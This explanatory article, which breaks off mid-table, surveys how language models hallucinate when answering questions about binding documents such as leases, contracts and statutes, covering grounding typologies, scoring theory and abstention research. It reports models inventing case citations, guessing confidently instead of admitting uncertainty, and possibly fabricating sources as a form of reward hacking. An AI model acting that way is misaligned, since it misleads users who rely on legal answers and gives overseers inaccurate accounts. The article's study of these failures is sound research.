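# Hallucination and groundedness when language models answer questions about binding documents

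## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in a binding document?

People use large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, to answer questions about binding documents. A binding document fixes rights or duties for someone; examples are statutes, regulations, contracts, company policies and court judgments. An answer about a binding document is grounded when the document supports it. Models sometimes give answers that the document does not support, and these read just as smoothly as grounded ones. Lawyers and computer scientists call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors the word covers.

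The most notorious hallucinations are citations to sources that never existed. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys over a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Verma points out in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) that a database lookup catches most invented citations. Citations to real cases that do not support the point at issue are harder to catch. To find them, someone has to open the source and decide whether it supports the statement, which requires a standard for what counts as support.

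### How a language model produces an answer

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It answers a question (the prompt) piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". It added that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic material, because the training text contains so much of it.

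A model's parametric knowledge is what it absorbed in training. A model works closed-book when it answers from this knowledge alone, and open-book when the source text is in its prompt. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, illustrates the difference with the year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. A closed-book model will probably get such a famous date right, but for an obscure case it may produce a realistic-looking year that is wrong. An open-book model can copy the year from the record.

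Few users paste in the right document themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the prompt with the question. The model still generates its answer by prediction, so the passages make a faithful answer more likely but don't guarantee one. They do give the reader a definite text to check the answer against.

### What a binding document demands

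A rough paraphrase of a reliable source is good enough for most questions, but an answer about a binding document must be more exact, partly because a small phrase can reverse what the document provides. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and had annotators compare each with the same 17 statements, including one that the recipient may share confidential information with employees. A typical agreement forbids disclosure to any person and then, in the same sentence, makes an exception for employees, so reading only the first half gives the wrong answer. In the contracts that Koreeda and Manning examined for this pattern, an exception within the same sentence or list item changed the result in 12% of the comparisons. In another 7%, the exception was elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away. Definitions can also change the answer. Permission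 to share with "Representatives" covers outside advisers only if the contract defines the word to include them.

When an answer puts words in quotation marks, even a harmless synonym is an error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types, one of which is misquotation. Its example replaces "falls within those carve-outs" with "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same, but the court didn't write those words. References have to be exact too. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI systems, has a separate category for answers that name the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph.

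The version of the document also matters, because a repealed statute can read just as it did when it was in force. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) lists outdated provisions among the forms of legal hallucination, along with rules from the wrong legal system. The benchmark *CaseFacts* (2026) labels claims about US Supreme Court decisions "overruled" when they rest on a holding that a later case overturned, though such a claim may match its source word for word. Magesh and colleagues found an example in Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis. It answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case only described *Casey*.

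Sometimes the document does not address the question. If a lease has no term on subletting, the statement that tenants usually need the landlord's consent may be true of most leases, but it does not answer a question about this one. The person asking needs to know that the lease does not settle the matter, because their rights then depend on something else, such as a statute, a later agreement or a court decision.

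### Claims and their relation to a source

A long answer can mix supported and unsupported statements, so it has to be checked in smaller units. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from New York federal law. Two answers explain in the same words when a party must preserve evidence, but they differ on when the duty ends. According to the first, it lasts until the lawsuit is over or the party no longer has good reason to expect one. According to the second, it lasts until the lawsuit is over "or when the party files a motion to dismiss". Only half of one sentence is wrong, but a lawyer who relied on it could destroy evidence in the middle of a lawsuit.

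Checking an answer claim by claim isolates such an error. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check against a source on its own. This idea draws heavily on *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021), which proposed the standard "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* that the system offers as its source if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

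A statement has to be interpretable by itself before the test can be applied. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested alone, because nobody can tell who he was or when. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and a passage with his birth date and the release date supports that, because his age can be calculated from them. Rashkin and colleagues also tie each statement to a time, which suits law well because "the notice period is 30 days" may fit this year's policy but not last year's. They deliberately leave open whether the source itself is right, which they consider a separate judgment about its quality.

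The test "According to *P*, *s*" has only two outcomes, but a claim can fail it either because the document contradicts the claim or because the document doesn't settle it. Koreeda and Manning therefore used three labels for contracts, and Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, did the same for court decisions. Their function *V* returns 1 if a decision *D* supports a claim *C*, −1 if it contradicts the claim, and 0 ("not found") if it does not contain enough to settle the matter. To build contradicted claims, Demir and Canbaz had a model turn "affirmed" into "reversed", change "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", or credit the majority with the dissent's view. For claims not found, the model added a precedent that the court never cited, or a plausible sentence length that the opinion never gives.

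The three labels overlap with an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of news articles and called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material from outside. These terms correspond only loosely to "contradicts the source" and "adds to the source", though people often treat them as equivalent. For example, one of the paper's intrinsic hallucinations calls Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article neither confirms nor denies, so under the three labels the claim would be "not found". To decide what to do with a claim, a reader needs to know how it relates to the text, which the three labels record, rather than where the wrong material came from,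 which the older terms record.

Maynez and colleagues were also willing to accept additions that were true. A summary may be better if it supplies the year of an election from background knowledge, though more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong in the systems they tested, which are now old. True additions are not acceptable in an answer about a lease or a statute, because the reader wants to know what the text provides and even a true addition misleads them about its contents.

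### Correct, grounded, or both

Any answer to a legal query raises two separate questions, whether it is true and whether its source supports it. Magesh and colleagues based their typology on these questions and used it to measure hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in three commercial tools in spring 2024.

They first ask whether a response is correct, meaning factually right and relevant. Any inaccurate statement makes the whole response incorrect, and a response that declines to answer or misses the point is a refusal. For correct responses only, they go on to the citations. A response is grounded if its key propositions carry valid references to relevant legal documents, misgrounded if it cites sources that do not support them or do not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. These judgments yield three outcomes:

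| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct and grounded |
| Incomplete | A refusal, or correct with no citation |
| Hallucinated | Incorrect, or correct but misgrounded |

Magesh and colleagues count a true answer with a bad citation as a hallucination, just like a false answer, which is disputable. Their defence starts with LexisNexis's advertising of "linked hallucination-free legal citations". That claim is true if "hallucination" covers only invented sources, since the links did lead to real documents. But by that definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues call that result irrational, and it is hard to disagree. A bad citation also does harm of its own, because it leads readers to think they could verify the answer in the cited source. An answer without citations doesn't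 create that impression, so they class it as incomplete.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they use "grounded" more narrowly than computer scientists usually do. In computer science, an answer is grounded if the documents supplied support it; Magesh and colleagues also require those documents to be the governing law. The computer-science sense more cleanly separates whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is legally correct, since a grounded claim can still be wrong in law because its source is outdated or inapplicable. A hallucination is then a statement that is false, or that wrongly presents a source as supporting it. The second kind includes the misgrounded citation, which cites a real source that does not support the claim.

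*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hallucination is output inconsistent with what the model had access to, in training or in the prompt, whether or not it is false. Suppose a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the games took place according to that document, and the model replies "Paris". Under this definition, the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games did take place in Paris. A model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The paper separates hallucination from factual error for practical reasons. Deciding what is true requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and controversial. The two problems also have different remedies, since abstaining when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge.

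This division is sensible for someone building a model, but it leaves out too much for someone asking about the law, since a model that recites a repealed statute from its training data would pass. The Mars example does carry over well to binding documents. If a contract contains an absurd term, that term is the right answer to "what does the contract provide?" *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures, and two hallucination rates are comparable only if they count the same errors.

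### One lease, five answers

Take an invented clause from a residential lease:

> 12. Deposit. (1) The Tenant shall pay a deposit of $1,500 on signing this lease. (2) The Landlord shall return the deposit within 21 days after the Tenant returns the keys, less the reasonable cost of repairing damage that the Tenant has caused. (3) The Landlord shall make no deduction for ordinary wear and tear.

No other clause mentions the deposit, and for now no statute overrides the lease. The tenant asks, "When must the landlord return my deposit?" Here are five possible answers and the outcome for each under Magesh and colleagues' typology.

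| Answer | Relation to the lease | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within 21 days after you return the keys, less the reasonable cost of repairing damage you caused (clause 12(2))." | Supported | Accurate | Clause 12(2) provides exactly this. |
| "Within 21 days after you return the keys." | Supported | Incomplete | True, but the tenant has no reference to check. |
| "Within 21 days after you return the keys (clause 12(3))." | Supported, by a different paragraph | Hallucinated | Clause 12(3) concerns wear and tear, so the citation is misgrounded. |
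| "Within 30 days after you return the keys (clause 12(2))." | Contradicted | Hallucinated | The clause gives the landlord 21 days. |
| "Within 21 days after you return the keys, with interest (clause 12)." | Deadline supported; interest not found | Hallucinated | The lease has no term on interest. |

The second and third answers leave out the deduction for damage. Magesh and colleagues count a partly complete answer as correct, so the omission does not change how they would classify either answer. They would call the second answer "ungrounded" because it cites nothing, even though the lease supports its claim.

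Readers are most likely to miss the error in the fifth answer, because most of it is right. If a local statute entitles tenants to interest, the claim about interest is legally correct, but it is still not in the lease, and the reference to clause 12 is still misleading. Without that reference, the sentence would be correct but incomplete, because it would cite no source. If the statute instead requires landlords to return deposits within 14 days, whatever the lease provides, the first answer is still fully supported by clause 12(2) but is wrong about what the landlord must do.

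If the tenant asks directly whether the landlord owes interest under the lease, the grounded reply is that the lease does not settle it. This reply is a claim about the document, not a refusal to answer. It is harder to check than a claim that the lease supports or contradicts something, because the reader must go through the whole lease to confirm that it is silent, rather than find one relevant sentence. In *ContractNLI*, annotators therefore marked the relevant sentences when a contract supported or contradicted a claim, and had nothing to mark when it did neither.

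### When readers disagree about the text

The clause was easy because the tenant asked about a number. Suppose instead that she pushed the keys through the landlord's letterbox on a Friday evening and he found them on Monday. Any date given for the deposit then depends on whether she "returned the keys" on Friday or Monday. A landlord's lawyer could choose the other day, so whether the lease supports that date depends on who is reading it.

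In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024) had two models write the next paragraph of a judicial opinion, given the text so far and the cases to cite, and compared the result with the judge's paragraph. The usual scoring methods treat every difference from the judge's text as a fault, but legal analysis has no single correct version, so Hou and colleagues call the differences "gaps", a neutral word. Some gaps are harmless. For example, a judge may cite three cases in a row for one proposition where the model discusses each in turn. Other gaps are errors, such as misreporting a cited case or citing one that does not exist. Working with legal experts, they labeled 40 generated paragraphs, and harmless differences made up more than a third of the labels. Scoring those paragraphs by their resemblance to the judge's would therefore have penalized a good deal of acceptable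 work.

They then define hallucination broadly, counting repetition, informal style and badly formatted citations. Someone who relies on a lease needs a narrower definition. The gaps they consider harmless mostly concern how a writer arranges authorities, an easier question than what a law means. On the meaning of laws, they observe only that experienced lawyers disagree, including the justices of the US Supreme Court, who interpreted the same constitution differently in their concurring and dissenting opinions in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, the 2022 abortion case.

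Case law complicates groundedness further because lawyers often cite a decision for its similarity to their own case, even when no sentence in it states their proposition. Verma suggests this is one reason legal citations are hard to check with software, since two passages can discuss the same doctrine and support different propositions. The labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not found" don't cover a proposition that is supported by analogy only if the court accepts the analogy.

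Two studies suggest that trained people can apply these labels fairly consistently. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth labeler re-mark 48 responses using only their written criteria, and the final labels matched in 85.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, usually considered substantial. In Verma's study, three legal analysts judged whether citations supported their propositions, and all three agreed on 90% of a sample from court opinions and 80% of one from briefs. Those samples held ten citations each, and the wrong citations in the study were ones that Verma had altered on purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how often analysts would agree on contested readings. The results also suggest some caution about small differences between systems, since about one label in seven changed with the labeler in Magesh and colleagues' check, the larger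 of the two.

The test of Rashkin and colleagues leaves room for disagreement about who the "generic hearer" is and what the "chosen level of confidence" should be, but applying it to law requires someone to define both. Magesh and colleagues note that legal documents are written mostly for other lawyers and assume a great deal of background. A tenant and a judge may interpret clause 12(2) differently, and the judge's interpretation counts when money depends on it. An answer can avoid part of this difficulty by separating the wording from its application. Any reading of the clause supports the claim that the 21 days run from the return of the keys, but only one reading supports the claim that they began on Friday. A grounded answer about the letterbox would tell the tenant that the lease does not settle whether they began that day.

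## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Sometimes the only good answer is "the lease does not settle this" or "I don't know", but language models often give a specific answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

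Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text, and they prove that a model that imitates well will make errors even if the text contains none. In post-training, developers adjust this base model to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use at this stage reward guessing. The proof about pretraining matters most for closed-book answers.

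### Producing a valid answer and recognizing one

The proof compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a candidate answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues call the judging task "Is-It-Valid", or IIV. Half of its examples are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every possible response, and a response counts as "valid" if its probability is above a certain cut-off. A model that rarely produced errors would have to give them low probabilities, so it would also do well at IIV. A model that does badly at IIV must therefore produce errors.

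Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper makes this exact:

> err ≥ 2 · err(IIV) − max|V(c)| / min|E(c)| − δ

- err is the share of the model's responses that are errors, when the prompts come from the same distribution as in training.
- err(IIV) is the share of examples that the model misclassifies in the Is-It-Valid test, with the cut-off at 1/min|E(c)|.
- V(c) is the set of valid responses to a prompt *c*, which can include "I don't know", and E(c) is the set of plausible wrong ones. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones, so it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
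- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces responses that it rates above the cut-off and how often those same responses occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 appears because valid examples and errors each make up half of the test, so a mistake on the test counts half as much as one in the model's writing. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve those predictions.

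An invented example shows how close the bound can come to the true error rate. A model has to name the day of the year on which a county court decided a certain case. The training text never mentions the day and the model always answers with a date, so it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date as invalid. It is right about the wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err(IIV) is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

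### Facts that appear only once

How often a model faces such a question depends on how much its training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They call a fact a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data. The share of singletons in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if a fifth of the decision dates in a collection are for cases the collection mentions only once, about a fifth of further dates from the same source will be for cases the collection never mentions.

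For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, this leads to a second bound. With *N* training examples and a singleton rate sr, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E(c)| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound includes correction terms that depend heavily on the amount of data, so the minimum is roughly 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. A base model can't avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, because it would no longer be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to the minimum, so the singleton rate is a fair estimate of the lowest error rate such a model can reach on facts of this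 kind.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. In it, they report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

### From birthdays to case law

Many legal facts seem to be singletons. A trial court's ruling on a routine motion may be online in one place, and a town's rule on fence heights may appear only on the town's website. Landmark cases such as *Brown v. Board of Education* appear far too often to be singletons, which helps explain why closed-book models are more reliable on the dates of landmark cases than on the dates of obscure ones.

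The analogy is loose, though, because the theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, but legal rules resemble each other. Deadlines tend to be round numbers, towns copy each other's ordinances, and lower courts follow higher ones. A model that has never seen a town's rule may still guess it correctly, so the singleton rate can overstate how often the model errs. The same patterns make the remaining errors harder to notice. If most towns allow 30 days for an appeal and one allows 45, an answer of "30 days" for that town will look right to almost everyone.

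The bound is also useless when there are few possible answers. If the question is whether a court affirmed or reversed, there is only one wrong answer, so the correction 2/min|E(c)| equals 2 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

The theorem does not explain invented case citations well either. Kalai and colleagues discuss the similar problem of references to books and articles. Published works are usually mentioned many times, on personal web pages and in other works' reference lists, so few of them should be singletons. Yet models are known for inventing references. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Much the same is probably true of case citations, at least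 for cases that later opinions cite often.

In a "poor model" error, the training data contained the information but the model failed to represent it well. Better models can remove these errors. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The theorem does not cover these, because it assumes that the text has no errors.

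### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training reduces hallucination, and in principle it could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with any chance of being right, even a one-in-365 guess at a date, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

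Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit but may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that language models used as graders favor longer responses and sometimes mark fluent hallucinations as correct.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues got these results:

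| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although the model gives almost four wrong answers for every correct one. Anyone who had to act on the answers without checking them would be better off with GPT-5-mini.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and telling the model the penalty. They choose a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*). This is higher than the score for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *t*.

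| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The September 2025 text mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, answering would have a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" at any confidence above two thirds.

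The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong filing deadline can end a lawsuit, so a litigant might want a threshold of 99%, while a law student looking for a place to start reading might accept 50%. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary threshold in each question, because they think it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary with the problem and the user. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

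In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on questions with and without a stated penalty for errors. The tests included a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

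Kalai and colleagues also found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model that errors are heavily penalized evidently helps, but these models were too confident to make good use of the information.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

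Mathematics can prove that right-or-wrong tests reward guessing, but showing that those tests made today's models guess takes an experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve open models from successive stages of training on 900 questions, a third of them about US federal case law. Some questions concerned well-known works, some real but obscure ones, and others had no correct citation. Naboulsi predicted in advance that fabrication would increase most steeply for the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate a citation is strongest.

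For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training. But it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the prediction failed. It failed again when Naboulsi added three more models.

A simple explanation based on rewards doesn't fit the timing either. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, before the stages that train it on people's preferences or reward it for correct results. Base models also had less opportunity to fabricate because they seldom cited anything; one included a citation in only 5% of its answers.

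Naboulsi's clearest result is that asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. (Under the scoring procedure exactly as registered, the share rose from 32% to 57%.) Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it from 34% to only about 45%. The request for citations had a similar effect on questions about case law. A lawyer who asks a closed-book model for supporting authorities may therefore get more invented ones, at least from models like these, which had 8 to 72 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading commercial systems.

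Naboulsi concludes that models may fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced, but that this is unproven. Instruction-following could explain the same results, since a model trained to do what it is asked will produce two citations when someone asks for two. To test which explanation is right, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of fabrication changes.

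### Reasoning and abstention

Training a model to reason, by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, can make it worse at noticing that a question has no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found this in two models that they could compare with their versions before reasoning training. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing fact or warning that the question rests on a false premise.

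Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models that Naboulsi used too. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made these models abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. This is compatible with Naboulsi's finding that fabrication rose, because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to decline some questions while also learning to supply citations in the answers it does give.

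When the context lacked a detail needed for the answer, however, post-training made abstention worse, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. A tenant's question about interest under a lease with no term on interest is similar, so questions about binding documents most often need this kind of abstention.

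These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The GPT-5-mini result above shows that a later reasoning model can abstain often, so reasoning training does not necessarily destroy the ability to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention with an instruction describing when not to answer, though they doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

### What happens inside the model

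Several studies suggest that a model can fail to abstain even when it has some internal signal that the question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. Other researchers have traced some hallucinations to misfires in internal circuits that recognize names and other entities.

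In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from three datasets, two of which supply passages that may or may not contain the answer. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

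The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. But the margin still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component to find the ones responsible. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another, and kept the components whose gates resisted. In a typical model, this left about 5% of components. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

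Intervention experiments partly support this explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention components up to threefold, the rate of answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But the rate of needless abstention on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the change mostly made the models more cautious in general. Even with 1,000-fold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

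Removing the abstention components made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the components that promoted answering also made them answer more often, and it made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question. Those components apparently help the model tell what it can answer, as well as pushing it toward an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination of this kind as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That fits the scoring argument well, since a model trained to guess when unsure would answer despite internal signs of uncertainty. But the study did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it cannot show what caused the guessing. It also covers only unanswerable questions, and a model that confidently misstates a real statute may have no internal signs of uncertainty.

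### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several proofs seem to show that engineering cannot eliminate hallucination. According to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as a mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answer to every input, and prove that every model will have some mismatches. Work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

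Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They imagine a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Their theorem allows for this because a system that abstains so often is badly calibrated in their sense, which makes δ large and removes the minimum error rate. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although its accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer.

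The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they define hallucination differently. If a hallucination is any mismatch with the true answer, then "I don't know" is presumably a hallucination whenever an answer exists, so a model can't avoid hallucinating by abstaining. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala uses another definition. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in their framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. For someone asking about a statute, an honest "I don't know" is unhelpful but not misleading, so the definition that Kalai and colleagues use is more relevant.

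The database example still proves less than a user would like. The database avoids errors because someone fixed its questions in advance and checked the answers. A system that accepts any question about any statute has to judge when it is unsure, and it can get that wrong too. The trade-off between validity and range also remains, since the database achieves its reliability by answering very few questions. Questions about a single document are a favorable case, because the text is finite and "the lease does not settle it" is often the correct answer.

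Models still have an incentive to guess when they have access to the text. Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring argument applies equally to models with search or retrieval. If the search finds nothing useful, guessing still earns a higher expected score on a right-or-wrong test than admitting that the answer is missing.

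## Why do models depart from a document they have been given?

Suppose a service contract lets either party end it on 45 days' written notice, while most similar contracts in a model's training text require 30. A user pastes the whole contract into the prompt and asks how much notice she must give. The model answers "30 days" because it relies on its parametric knowledge instead of the contract. Better retrieval could not have prevented this error, since the right clause was already in the prompt.

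A model may depart from a contract because it relies on memory instead of the text. It may also invent an answer when the contract gives none, miss a clause in a long prompt, or misread a short prompt.

### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers create this conflict by altering a fact that the model probably learned in training. In 2023, Yu and colleagues told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" is using the prompt, while one that answers "Warsaw" is using what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 open models. They paired 218 countries with wrong capitals and also altered facts about athletes, books, companies and official languages.

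A model that departs from its document and answers "Warsaw" is at least right about the world, but the answer "30 days" is wrong if the contract says 45, because the parties were free to agree on that number.

Larger models relied on memory more often, though partly because the smaller ones had memorized less. Some small models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a misleading prompt. Seventeen of the 31 models also relied on memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this pattern. Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced the share of answers from memory by about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by about 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

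The wording of the question mattered more than any of these factors. Replacing a plain question with a sentence for the model to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed the share of answers from memory by as much as 95 percentage points in one model. How often a model follows a document therefore depends partly on the prompt format, and a rate measured with one format is a poor guide to the rate with others.

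Models also follow a false claim more readily when a fluent passage supports it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), the probability of the answer in the prompt rose in all 31 models, with a median increase of 19 points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes an old disagreement that this result helps to explain. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored an altered passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models accepted a contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped one name for another in existing passages, so the remaining details still fitted the original name, whereas Xie's team used passages that were coherent throughout.

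A well-drafted contract is also coherent, which should help. But it usually states its notice period only once, without any surrounding text that would make 45 days more plausible than 30.

### What the stronger models do

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, the model read a sentence with a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong director, and then the question. In another, the model had already answered from memory when the user presented the same sentence as a new source that disagreed. These are the shares of replies that followed the sentence, for the third of the questions about the best-known subjects:

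| Model | Sentence shown at once | Sentence shown after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% |
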